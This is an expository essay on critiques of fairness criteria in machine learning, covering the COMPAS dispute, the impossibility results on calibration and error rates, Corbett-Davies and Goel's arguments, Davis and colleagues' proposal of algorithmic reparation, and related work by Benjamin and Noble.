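# Jenny L. Davis's critique of fairness as neutrality in machine learning

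## Fairness criteria in machine learning and the case for them

Jenny L. Davis is a professor of sociology at Vanderbilt University who studies how design and society shape each other. In *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026), she and Apryl Williams, a scholar of digital studies at the University of Michigan, dispute the dominant ideal in the ethics of algorithms, which is that an algorithm should be fair. They argue that efforts toward fairness keep failing and that repair for past injustice should replace fairness as the ideal.

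Davis's critique is aimed at fair machine learning, the research field that defines fairness mathematically and adjusts algorithms to meet the definition. Most of its definitions express some form of neutrality, meaning that an algorithm should neither favour nor disfavour any social group. The field has serious reasons for seeking neutrality. Banks, hospitals and courts use statistical predictions when deciding whom to lend to, treat or detain, and many officials adopted those predictions because they distrusted unaided human judgement. A precise definition of fairness gives outsiders a standard for testing the predictions.

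### From past records to a decision

A risk model starts from records of people whose outcome is already known. For a court, each record holds what a judge could have seen about a past defendant (age, criminal history, the charge) and whether police arrested that person again within, say, two years. A learning procedure searches for the formula that best predicts rearrest from the other information. For a new defendant with features x, the formula estimates r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of the outcome Y among people with the same features. Vendors often convert the estimate into a score from 1 to 10.

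To use the score, someone has to pick a threshold above which the court detains. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the threshold from costs and benefits. Under its rule, the court detains a person when r(x) is at least the cost of detaining one person divided by the benefit of preventing one crime. If preventing a violent crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, the threshold is 50%. If it is worth four times as much, the threshold falls to 25%. Choosing the threshold is therefore a value judgement, and people who accept the same statistical estimate of risk can still disagree about where to set it.

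Any threshold short of perfect foresight produces mistakes, and three measures describe them:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who would not reoffend whom the tool nonetheless flags as high risk.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who do reoffend whom the tool rates as low risk.
- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

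The false positive rate (FPR) and positive predictive value (PPV) have different denominators. FPR is the proportion of non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged, while PPV is the proportion of flagged people who went on to reoffend. Most of the dispute over COMPAS, discussed below, stems from this difference.

### Three criteria and the reasons for them

The simplest fairness criterion is anti-classification, which forbids an algorithm from using protected attributes, the traits such as race or sex on which the law restricts discrimination. Two people who match on everything else must get the same decision. American constitutional law supports this rule, since courts treat any government decision that explicitly sorts people by race as suspect. So does the moral intuition that people should be judged on their own record and not their group's. But leaving out protected attributes does not always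 prevent discrimination. As Corbett-Davies and Goel note, literacy tests did not mention race and still kept Black Americans from voting until the 1960s. Stricter versions of the rule therefore also ban proxies, which are variables that stand in for a protected attribute, as a women's college on a CV does for sex. Nobody has found a good way to decide which proxies to ban, because nearly every variable that helps prediction correlates with some protected attribute.

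Classification parity concerns results instead of inputs. It requires a chosen measure, such as the false positive rate, to be equal across groups. If one group's false positive rate is twice another's, a defendant in the first group who would not reoffend is twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as a similar defendant in the second. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, observe that such people "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". A cruder form, demographic parity, requires each group to receive positive decisions at the same rate, whatever the outcomes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring or admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional numbers, but hard to motivate in predicting crime.

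Calibration requires that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. Without it, the same score can mean different things for different groups. If a 7 meant a 40% risk for one racial group and a 60% risk for another, a judge who knew this would have a clear incentive to read the score differently according to the defendant's race, which neutrality was supposed to prevent.

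### The COMPAS dispute

Many US courts use COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe (since renamed Equivant), to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) for the news organisation ProPublica, called the software biased against Black people, based on evidence from Broward County, Florida. A companion piece on method, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), compared defendants' risk categories with whether they reoffended over the next two years. The tool predicted reoffending correctly 61% of the time, and violent reoffending only 20% of the time.

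COMPAS's error rates also differed by race. According to the summary in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022), among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as White defendants to be labeled high-risk. Among defendants who did reoffend, Black defendants were only about half as likely to be labeled low-risk. COMPAS thus had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for White defendants, and both differences disadvantaged Black defendants.

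Northpointe responded that PPV was similar across races, meaning that about the same share of the defendants COMPAS rated high risk in each race reoffended. Flores and colleagues separately showed that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova then reexamined the Broward data, which covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants, and found that both sides had their numbers right. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and its PPV was equal across race when the high-risk cutoff was 4 or higher. FPR and FNR were unequal at every cutoff, including the cutoff of 7 that some critics of ProPublica preferred.

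### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova's explanation is arithmetical. The base rate, p, is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, here the share who reoffend. For any group and any threshold,

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR).

The identity follows from counting. The tool catches a fraction 1−FNR of the reoffenders. Each correct flag brings (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones with it. Those wrong flags fall on the people who do not reoffend, who make up 1−p of the group. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates:

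| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 of 500 | 120 of 700 |
| FPR | 40% | 17% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both. Yet a person in group A who would never have reoffended is more than twice as likely to be flagged. Flagging another 160 people in group B who would not have reoffended would raise that group's FPR to 40%, but then only 180 of its 460 flags would be correct, a PPV of 39%. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so equal PPV meant that the error rates had to differ in some way.

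The imbalance can lead to unequal penalties. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a short penalty to everyone rated low risk and a long one to everyone rated high risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap in average penalty between the groups equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in FPR. If the high-risk label adds twelve months, members of group A who would not reoffend serve on average nearly three months more than their counterparts in group B. This gap is the best reason to care about FPR, and calibration does not address it.

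Kleinberg and colleagues reached a similar result for scores, with no threshold involved. They required calibration within each group and equal average scores across the two groups, separately for people who reoffend and people who do not. Calibration forces a group's average score to equal its base rate, p. If a is the average score of reoffenders and b is the average score of everyone else, then pa + (1−p)b = p in each group. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the only values that work for both groups are a = 1 and b = 0, which means certainty about every individual.

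Proofs of this kind are called impossibility results, and they leave two exceptions. When base rates are equal, a tool could satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, though it would be useless. When prediction is perfect, there are no errors to distribute. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even approximately satisfying all three conditions requires being close to one of these exceptions. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found that calibration can coexist with equality in a single error rate, such as the FNR, but only if the algorithm is no better than one that randomises some of an existing tool's predictions.

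Replacing the tool with a judge does not remove the dilemma, because the theorem applies to any method of assigning risk, human or mechanical. Green answers that the dilemma arises only when people consider the decision in isolation from the conditions around it. Viewed that way, a decision that is neutral by one reasonable standard is usually partial by another, so someone has to choose between the standards.

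### Corbett-Davies and Goel against all three criteria

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the impossibility theorems mainly expose conflicts among fairness criteria that were already defective, whereas many researchers had treated the choice among these criteria as a painful trade-off between desirable goals. Their review, which they later expanded with three co-authors, is the most careful defence of accurate prediction against the field's formal fairness criteria.

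They argue that anti-classification fails because protected attributes sometimes carry information that helps the people they describe. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. The expanded version, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), reports that about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, against about 65% of men. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5. A court that ignores sex therefore holds women to a harsher standard, which is why Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women.

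Classification parity faces a subtler objection, which economists call the problem of infra-marginality. A court's treatment of people close to the threshold shows whether it applies one standard to everyone. But a false positive rate also averages over people far from the threshold, so it changes with the mix of people in the group. Suppose police begin arresting many more people in group A for minor drug offences, and 300 of the new defendants pose no risk and are released. The group's false positive rate falls from 200 in 500 (40%) to 200 in 800 (25%). By that measure the tool has become fairer to group A, even though the extra arrests have left the group worse off.

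Bad prediction can also produce parity. Corbett-Davies and Goel took risk estimates for violent reoffending in Broward County and blurred those for Black defendants, merging low-risk and high-risk people until the false positive rates matched. Before the blurring, a randomly chosen Black reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen Black non-reoffender 76% of the time. Afterwards this fell to 57%, where a coin toss would give 50%. The court would then be choosing which Black defendants to detain largely by chance rather than by risk.

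Corbett-Davies and colleagues examined a less politically charged case, diabetes screening. In their data, diabetes affects 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% means testing 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. To test 75% of each group, doctors would have to use a threshold of 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Some Asian patients with a risk above 1.5% would then miss a test, and some White patients with a risk below it would have an unnecessary one, so it is hard to say who would benefit.

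They regard calibration as desirable but weak. A bank that wanted to refuse Black applicants could score everyone by postal district alone and ignore income and credit history. If Black and White residents of the same district default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in districts with high default rates. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood.

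In 2018 they recommended treating similarly risky people similarly. A designer should estimate risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes where they improve the estimate, and then apply the same threshold to everyone. If a given error is equally harmful no matter who is being assessed, this rule detains the fewest people for a given level of public safety. Any other rule would detain some people while releasing others who are more dangerous.

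Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that their argument depends on the quality of the data. Courts observe arrests, which are only a proxy for crime. Where police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a model will overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to White ones. They call this label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning" and suggest predicting violent offences, for which the racial make-up of arrests roughly matches victims' reports. They also grant that differences in reoffending are a product of past discrimination. But they maintain, and here Davis begins to disagree, that an algorithm is not unfair for accurately reflecting such a difference and that policymakers should decide what to do about it.

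The 2023 version partly moved away from the single threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues no longer list calibration as a separate criterion, since a model that is blind to a predictive trait is usually miscalibrated as well. They keep the single threshold for decisions like diabetes screening, where testing one person doesn't disadvantage anyone else. Where places are scarce or aims compete, as in college admissions, they recommend that decision-makers compare the consequences of each policy directly, and the best policies may set a different threshold for each group. The law may rule out such policies, since in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

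One of their examples shows that a parity rule can harm the patients it is meant to help. Using data modelled on a hospital's records, they supposed that a care programme had room for about 1,000 patients and enrolled those most likely to incur high medical costs. It enrolled 758 patients who did incur high costs, and 205 of all those enrolled were Black. A rule that equalised false negative rates across race enrolled 747 high-cost patients and only 113 Black patients. Black patients in these data were more often high-cost, so the original rule already missed a smaller share of those who were, and equalising the rates meant setting a higher threshold for Black patients. Among women aged 25 to 34 the pattern reversed, and parity increased the number of Black patients enrolled. Whom the criterion helped or harmed therefore depended on how the data were distributed.

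The field has accepted much of this criticism but has not agreed on a replacement. In *Fair Enough?* (2023, updated 2024), Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues call the demand for fair algorithms nearly meaningless until society makes further choices. They list ten that remain open, including which groups deserve protection, whether developers should collect sensitive data to check for bias, and how to treat combinations such as race and sex, which soon produce more subgroups than the available data can cover. They also cite a precedent from the United States, where researchers tried to define fairness in educational and employment tests after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. By the mid-1970s, these researchers had several statistical measures and knew that they were incompatible. The work had mostly stopped by the end of the decade, and Regoli and colleagues suggest that this was probably partly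 because researchers never agreed on what makes discrimination unfair.

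## Davis's argument that neutral fairness preserves inequality

Davis and her co-authors judge an algorithm by what it does to existing inequality, so a rule can treat every group alike and still fail their test. Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic Reparation*, apply that test to the three criteria that Corbett-Davies and Goel had reviewed. The conference manuscript of *Algorithmic Reparation*, the work of two sociologists and a computer scientist, contains an argument with four steps:

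1. Data come from people, and people live in an unequal society, so the data record its inequalities.
2. A neutral rule takes the recorded differences between groups as given.
3. Decisions made under the rule carry those differences forward, and they look objective because a computer produced them.
4. People who build algorithms have a duty to reduce structural inequality rather than aggravate it.

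Davis and her coauthors conclude that designers should give up neutrality and direct resources to the groups that institutions have systematically denied them. They argue that nobody should use an algorithm that cannot do this. They call their proposal algorithmic reparation.

Steps 1 to 3 describe how algorithms behave, while step 4 is a moral premise that the three authors say they assume. The conclusion depends on this premise, because someone could accept the whole description and still hold that legislatures are responsible for repairing the inequality and that the designer of a risk score is responsible only for making it accurate.

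Davis and colleagues list several ways in which inequality gets into an algorithm. Its goal may be unjust, its data may be unrepresentative, or it may rely on a poor proxy, such as arrests as a measure of crime. It may also treat real differences as natural when oppression created them. Their example is health insurance priced on rates of chronic illness, which penalises Black men and rewards White women. The illness rates are accurate, so better sampling and measurement would not change those prices. Davis's position therefore differs from the more familiar complaint that algorithms learn from bad data.

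### Algorithmic idealism

Davis and colleagues argue that fairness researchers overlook such a case because of what they call algorithmic idealism, the habit of designing algorithms as if society were already a meritocracy. A designer who believes that opportunity is equal will attribute unequal outcomes to prejudiced managers or faulty statistics and try to correct those.

The idea draws on *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020), which compares fair machine learning with ideal theory in political philosophy. An ideal theorist describes a perfectly just society and then measures the real one by its distance from that standard. Trying to close the gap directly can fail to make society more just. For example, ending race-conscious policies would not necessarily make an unjust society more just, even though a just society might ignore race, because those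 policies may be undoing earlier harm.

Fazelpour and Lipton find the same fault in fairness metrics. Most are symmetric, meaning that the result does not depend on which group is ahead. In American higher education, demographic parity fails both between Asian and White students and between Black and White students. Asian students are ahead of White students despite a history of discrimination, whereas Black students are behind because of one. Under a symmetric metric, both gaps count as violations, with no basis for responding to them differently.

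Algorithmic idealism is too strong as a claim about what researchers believe. Corbett-Davies and Goel do not think that society is a meritocracy, and they attribute group differences in reoffending to past discrimination. The charge is more accurate as a description of the formulas. The standard statistical metrics use a person's features, group, outcome and predicted outcome, and none of these variables records how the groups came to differ, though the researchers who use them may know that history.

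Davis and colleagues add that automation can't be neutral, because any distribution of resources makes inequality worse, reduces it or reinforces it as it stands. They argue that machine learning also tends to intensify its own results, because its decisions seem free of human discretion, its workings are hard to inspect, and officials often have no technical means of reversing an outcome. In predictive policing, for example, officers record more crime where they patrol, and a model trained on those records can send them back to the same places, as Corbett-Davies and Goel explain.

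But only some systems have these features. According to its maker, the COMPAS pretrial risk model uses only six variables, and a company could publish a formula that short. The general claim also depends on counting an unchanged distribution as a failure, which again requires the moral premise in step 4.

In 2022 Williams and Davis directed the University of Michigan's *Algorithmic Reparation Workshop*, which was meant to start putting algorithmic reparation into practice. The workshop's statement describes the aim of fairness models as "aspirational neutrality" and argues that this aim ignores how history, identity and social systems are intertwined. It adds that such fairness "approximates colorblind racism". Sociologists use that term for ways of defending or overlooking racial inequality by declining to notice race, which people can do without being hostile to Black people.

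The comparison with colourblindness fits anti-classification best, since that rule requires the algorithm to ignore race. It fits the other two criteria less well, because an auditor cannot check false positive rates or calibration by race without first recording everyone's race. Like colourblindness, however, these criteria apply the same requirement to every group, whatever its history.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

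The main evidence against anti-classification in *Algorithmic Reparation* is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that a team began work in 2014 and eventually built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

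Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but had no guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations, though Amazon said they never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

Davis and colleagues present Amazon's tool as an example of anti-classification. They write that Amazon removed social identity characteristics from consideration and that the system still picked up gender through proxies. Dastin's report does not support the claim about removal, because it mentions only the later edits to particular terms. Davis and colleagues also define anti-classification as banning proxies as well as protected attributes, and a model that penalises the word "women's" is using a proxy for sex. Amazon's tool therefore never met the rule, so its failure cannot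 show what happens when a tool follows it.

The Amazon case counts against the weaker rule, which bans only the protected attribute. It also suggests that the stricter rule may be unworkable, because Amazon's models recognised about 50,000 terms and no engineer could have checked every combination of them for hints of the applicant's sex. Davis could fairly reply that a rule nobody can follow is a poor guide to design, but that is a different objection from the claim that the rule preserves inequality when people follow it.

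A better example for her purposes is an experiment by Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, which Fazelpour and Lipton describe, using graduate admissions data from a computer science programme. The algorithm could not use gender directly (the weaker form of anti-classification) but had to admit men and women at equal rates (demographic parity). It met both conditions by favouring subfields that women had more often chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those that men dominated, such as machine learning. This put women who applied in machine learning at a disadvantage, although a diversity policy would most want to recruit them because their field had the greatest shortage of women.

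As an alternative, Davis and colleagues would make gender a primary variable in the hiring model. The model would add weight to applications from women, trans and non-binary people, and might reduce scores that reflect stereotypical signs of White masculinity. They also expect that as more women, trans and non-binary people reach senior posts, such careers will come to look normal and the path to them will get easier. They say a company that cannot achieve these ends should not use machine learning to hire.

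For Amazon's tool, the last option was probably the right one. Dastin reported that it often recommended unqualified candidates and that its results were close to random. Giving women extra weight would have put more of them on the shortlist without making the tool better at finding good engineers, because weighting can only work on a score that already measures something relevant to the job.

### Equal error rates and unequal harm

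Davis and colleagues argue that a wrongful flag harms some people more than others, a difference that classification parity does not account for. A criminal record or time in prison is bad for anyone, but they cite research showing that the damage compounds for Black defendants, spreads to their families and communities, and widens racial gaps in wealth, health and family stability. Poor Black men are also more likely than any other group to come into contact with the police. Two groups could therefore have identical false positive rates while one suffers much more from the errors.

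This is a sound objection to reading equal error rates as equal treatment. Their account of COMPAS is less careful. They write that Black defendants reoffended at a lower rate than the algorithm predicted, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that its scores were roughly calibrated. Black defendants' higher false positive rate does not mean the scores overstated their reoffending rate as a group.

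Demographic parity ignores recorded outcomes, so it does not take differences in them as given. It can still preserve inequality through the pool of applicants. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply to a company that hires 10% of each group. The company hires 80 men and 20 women, so its new hires are 80% male, the same share as in the pool.

Parity can also hide inequality within a group, which is where intersectionality comes in. The theory holds that inequalities such as race, sex and class combine and cannot be understood one at a time. As Davis and colleagues recount, it arose in response to laws that overlooked people, such as Black women, who were disadvantaged in more than one way. Imagine 100 applicants in each of four groups, with these results:

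| | Men hired | Women hired | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

A company can hire half the applicants of each race and half of each sex, and so pass both tests of demographic parity, even though a Black woman is less than half as likely to be hired as a Black man. An auditor would notice this only by testing all four combinations of race and sex separately.

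Davis and colleagues want decision aids in criminal justice to actively protect poor communities of colour, especially poor Black men, rather than aim for parity. They describe algorithms that would keep Black men out of prison and police out of Black neighbourhoods. They do not say how much additional risk to the public, if any, a court should accept to achieve this. The unequal harm of detention is a reason to give that harm more weight, but it does not determine how much more.

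### Calibration and the making of base rates

Davis and colleagues correctly quote the formal definition of calibration, which is that outcomes should be independent of protected attributes, conditional on the risk score. They then explain it as a more nuanced version of anti-classification, in which an algorithm may consider identity only where identity has a demonstrable effect on the outcome. That is a different rule, because calibration restricts what scores mean but doesn't restrict which inputs produce them. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that even a score of 1 − r(x), which ranks everyone in exactly the wrong order, meets the formal definition.

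The criticism still holds despite the faulty explanation, because it concerns the outcome a tool is calibrated to predict. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in group A and half of those in group B. The recorded base rates will be 30% and 20%. A tool that predicts rearrest can be perfectly calibrated to these figures and still rate group A as riskier, even though the groups differ only in how much attention they get from the police.

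Davis and colleagues also claim that prison and policing cause crime. If so, part of the difference in base rates is real, and the criminal justice system helped create it. The two claims call for different remedies. If arrests misrepresent crime, the designer needs a better measure, and Corbett-Davies and Goel would agree. If past injustice has raised the true rate of offending, a better measure will still show the difference. Reparation requires more than accuracy only in this second case. Green holds that a real difference exists in the United States beyond any bias in arrests, and attributes it to oppression rather than to anything inherent in Black people.

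As a reparative alternative, Davis and colleagues suggest different thresholds for different racial groups. A Black defendant should need a higher risk score before a court treats him as likely to reoffend, and should qualify more easily for bail and parole. They would also adjust the statistics to account for heavy policing in poor communities of colour.

### The same diagnosis, a different remedy

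Davis and colleagues take their list of criteria from Corbett-Davies and Goel and agree that formal fairness rules can harm the people they are supposed to protect. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore recommend estimating risk as accurately as possible and, in most cases, applying one threshold to everyone, but Davis and colleagues see this as another neutral rule.

The argument from unequal harm fits within Corbett-Davies and Goel's framework, since they note that greater social harm from detaining Black defendants could justify separate thresholds. Their threshold for detention is a 25% risk when preventing a crime is worth four times the harm of a detention. If detaining a Black defendant does 50% more harm, once the court counts the effects on family and community, the threshold for Black defendants rises to 37.5%. The court would then release a Black defendant with a 30% risk but detain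 a White defendant with the same risk.

Corbett-Davies and Goel start with a common threshold and want a reason to depart from it. They also keep the estimate of risk separate from the policy based on it. Davis and colleagues start with the goal of repairing underlying inequalities and would judge any algorithm that left them alone inadequate. In hiring, they would change the score itself.

Someone would still have to choose the weights, and *Algorithmic Reparation* proposes a process for doing so but gives no figures. Professional archivists would help decide what data to collect and what to leave out, and the people a system affects would help design it. The manuscript also mentions an unfinished project, led by its third author, to build tools that audit decision systems and optimise them to reduce inequality.

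One of its models for this work is the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group whose audits of facial recognition led several companies to improve their systems' accuracy for dark-skinned women. That was progress towards equal accuracy, a conventional fairness goal. The group also joined campaigns against any police use of facial recognition, which is closer to what reparation would require.

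### When every prediction is correct

Davis's argument is distinct from the impossibility results, though the two are easy to confuse. The conference manuscript cites neither Kleinberg and colleagues nor Chouldechova's 2017 paper, though it cites a survey by Berk and colleagues that covers the incompatibilities. Davis and colleagues do enter that debate when they object that COMPAS was calibrated yet produced more false positives among Black defendants, which they treat as a technical weakness in Northpointe's defence. Chouldechova's identity already explains that imbalance.

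Davis's main objection does not depend on the conflict between error-rate parity and calibration, because it applies even to a perfect predictor, which satisfies both. If two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, a tool that makes no mistakes flags 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second. The false positive and false negative rates are zero in both groups, and the scores are calibrated. But if a flag means jail, the group that past injustice pushed towards crime goes to jail 2.5 times as often.

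Green makes this argument about pretrial detention. He concedes that perfect prediction would help low-risk Black defendants whom a judge might otherwise stereotype, but argues that it would also punish Black communities for conditions that others imposed on them. Only demographic parity would detect the difference in detention rates between the two groups. It would not show whether injustice caused that difference, and a court could satisfy it by jailing 300 more people from the second group who would never have reoffended.

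For Fazelpour and Lipton, the impossibility results only confirm that the world is not ideal. A decision-maker controls only the decisions, and no choice of decisions can remove every disparity at once. Changing the base rates can do more. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (2024) examines policies that alter the population they apply to, and proves that equalising outcomes between groups can allow otherwise incompatible criteria to be met at the same time. This requires a policymaker with enough freedom to equalise the base rates. In the example above, equal base rates would also end the gap in flags. A higher threshold for one group would put fewer of its members in jail but, at least at first, leave the base rates unchanged. Of the proposals in *Algorithmic Reparation*, the hiring scheme comes closest to changing the base rates, because it is hoped to affect who enters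 the profession.

### Design, use and the 2026 book

The harm a flag does depends on what people do with it, and Davis's earlier work on affordances helps explain how they respond. *'Affordances' for Machine Learning* (Davis, 2023) defines affordances as the ways in which a technology's features "shape, but do not determine" its functions and effects. In an interview, *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford* (Laddapong, 2021), she explained that technologies push and pull people with varying force. They may request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. The force also varies with a person's knowledge of the technology, their skill and how far institutions support their use of it.

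On this theory, a high risk score encourages a judge to detain someone but does not compel it. A court could instead respond to the same score by offering drug treatment or housing. If it did, a court using the perfect predictor would give 2.5 times as much help to the worse-off group, and an accurate, neutral rule would reduce inequality. Step 3 of the 2021 argument is therefore too general. Neutral prediction tends to preserve inequality when the resulting decision is a punishment or a refusal, as in all the criminal justice and hiring cases that Davis and her co-authors discuss.

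Davis and Williams's *The Injustice of Fairness*, which the University of California Press published in June 2026, extends the argument from machine learning to algorithmic ethics as a whole. According to the publisher, the book explains why algorithmic fairness "perpetually fails" and offers a framework and a blueprint for social change, with examples ranging from law and housing to health care and dating. In an endorsement, the media scholar Wendy Chun says it rethinks employment discrimination law and provides concrete analyses of the obstacles to reparation. The 2021 manuscript had named legal and institutional barriers but left addressing them for later.

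## Ruha Benjamin, Safiya Noble and other critics of neutral technology

Like Safiya Noble and Ruha Benjamin before them, Davis and her co-authors argue that a technology can be harmful even if nobody designed it to discriminate. Noble, who studies the internet at the University of California, Los Angeles, published *Algorithms of Oppression* in 2018. Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton University, published *Race after Technology* in 2019. Both books are mostly about commercial products, whereas Davis mainly criticizes the methods of fair machine learning. The three scholars also recommend different remedies.

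### Benjamin and the New Jim Code

Benjamin uses *The New Jim Code*, the title of her book's introduction, as a term for technologies that reproduce existing inequities while seeming "more objective or progressive" than the discrimination of an earlier era. The term alludes to Jim Crow, the system of legal segregation in the American South from the 1890s to the 1950s. Some of these technologies deliberately amplify hierarchies. Many more replicate social divisions by ignoring them, and a few worsen racial bias even though their designers meant to correct it. Benjamin judges all of them by their outcomes. An insurance adjuster who bases a decision on a credit score can perpetuate past racism without malice, because government housing and economic policies concentrated wealth among White Americans.

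In *Engineered Inequity*, the book's first chapter, Benjamin (2019) describes Beauty AI, a 2016 contest that its organisers advertised as the first beauty contest judged by artificial intelligence. Entrants sent in selfies without make-up, glasses or beards. Software trained on labelled photographs assessed their wrinkles, facial symmetry, skin colour, ethnicity and other features. More than 6,000 people from about 100 countries entered. Of the 44 winners, 38 were White, and only one finalist had visibly dark skin.

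The count of winners alone can't measure the bias, because the measurement also depends on how many of the entrants were White. But the case shows a limit of accuracy as a standard. A court can check a prediction of rearrest against what later happens, whereas no later event shows whether a beauty score was right. The software could be accurate only about the taste expressed in its training labels, so a perfectly accurate model would simply reproduce that taste. The team also hoped to learn about people's health from their photographs, so a preference for White faces could have carried over into judgements about who was healthy.

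Later in 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a more consequential case, a commercial tool that health insurers used to select patients for extra care. The tool predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Health providers spent less on Black patients, so a Black patient tended to be much sicker than a White patient with the same score. Ranking patients by their chronic illnesses would have doubled the number of Black patients selected.

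Benjamin's *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary in *Science*, praised the study but objected to its saying that Black patients "cost less" when, in her view, the health system values them less. The size of the improvement is a reason not to dismiss all technical fixes, but Benjamin worries that correcting the tool would leave the cause of the spending gap in place. She wants researchers to build tools that evaluate how institutions produce risk, so that the public can hold those institutions accountable.

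Davis shares this interest in causes, but she and Benjamin differ over how far to trust an algorithm that takes identity into account. Davis's hiring and court proposals use gender and race directly. Benjamin warns that the New Jim Code no longer requires colourblindness, because companies also profit from sorting people by race. She describes Netflix using viewing histories to guess who would respond to posters that made Black supporting actors look more prominent than they were in the films. She also cites the Russian company NTech Lab, which advertised ethnicity-recognition software for shops and health care. Police and immigration officials could use the same software. A reparative system that records race would carry a similar risk, because others could later use the records to target the people it was meant to help. Davis and her co-authors would give archivists and affected communities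 a say over the data, but it is unclear how much protection that would offer inside a commercial company.

Benjamin calls her remedies abolitionist. She expects little from revised user agreements or from companies regulating themselves, and she notes that only well-off people can refuse technology privately, as some Silicon Valley parents do by having nannies sign "no-phone contracts". She puts more hope in collective refusal, such as the walkout by Brooklyn students over a Facebook-designed programme that they said left them to teach themselves at computers, with 10 to 15 minutes of mentoring a week. Her idea of abolition also includes building things, and her book discusses Appolition, an app that put users' spare change towards bail for Black defendants. Such an app would pass Davis's test, since it directs resources to people who have been denied them by institutions, and it needs no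 risk score.

### Noble on search engines and the limits of fairness

Noble's best-known evidence is a Google search for "black girls" that she ran around 2010. Pornography was among the first results, though the query contained no sexual terms. Google later changed the results for that phrase. Noble argued that correcting individual queries did not address the cause, which was that the public treats Google's rankings as reliable information even though Google is an advertising business.

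A few searches cannot show how common such results are, but Benjamin also cites more systematic work by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found that online search results linked Black names to arrest records much more often than they did White names. According to an explanation Benjamin quotes, Google's algorithms learned from users who clicked on advertisements making this link, then showed the advertisements to everyone else. The standard fairness criteria would not detect this. A search engine could predict clicks perfectly and still rank pornography first, much as the use of a perfect risk score can still result in more of one group being jailed.

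Noble and Matthew Le Bui, a communications scholar, extended the argument to AI ethics in *We're Missing a Moral Framework of Justice in Artificial Intelligence* (Bui and Noble, 2020), where they question whether the fairness initiatives of companies and universities can solve the problems that prompted them. They contrast those initiatives with growing calls to regulate, dismantle or ban some systems, and with community organisations' increasingly successful challenges to technologies such as facial recognition. Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, connects such demands for justice with the idea that an algorithm's moral properties come from the social systems around it, not from the model itself. Davis's argument relies on the same idea.

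Green cites Bui and Noble, among others, for the point that technology companies benefit from formal definitions of fairness, which they can adopt without major political or economic concessions. Weinberg (2022), in *Rethinking Fairness*, a survey of 58 critical works, summarises Rodrigo Ochigame's research on a precedent in American insurance. When civil rights and feminist activists objected to pricing insurance by risk group, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a technical and apolitical matter. The debate shifted from whether insurers should classify people by risk at all to whether their predictions were accurate. This history shows that an industry can use a fairness standard to resist regulation, though it is not evidence that today's fairness researchers want that result.

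Noble's remedies are regulation and public alternatives to commercial search. On the podcast *My Robot Teacher*, she discussed what a public-interest technology ecosystem could look like. In *The Questions For AI*, an interview with Wakelee-Lynch, she said that AI is best approached critically.

| | Main target | Preferred remedy | Can algorithms serve repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
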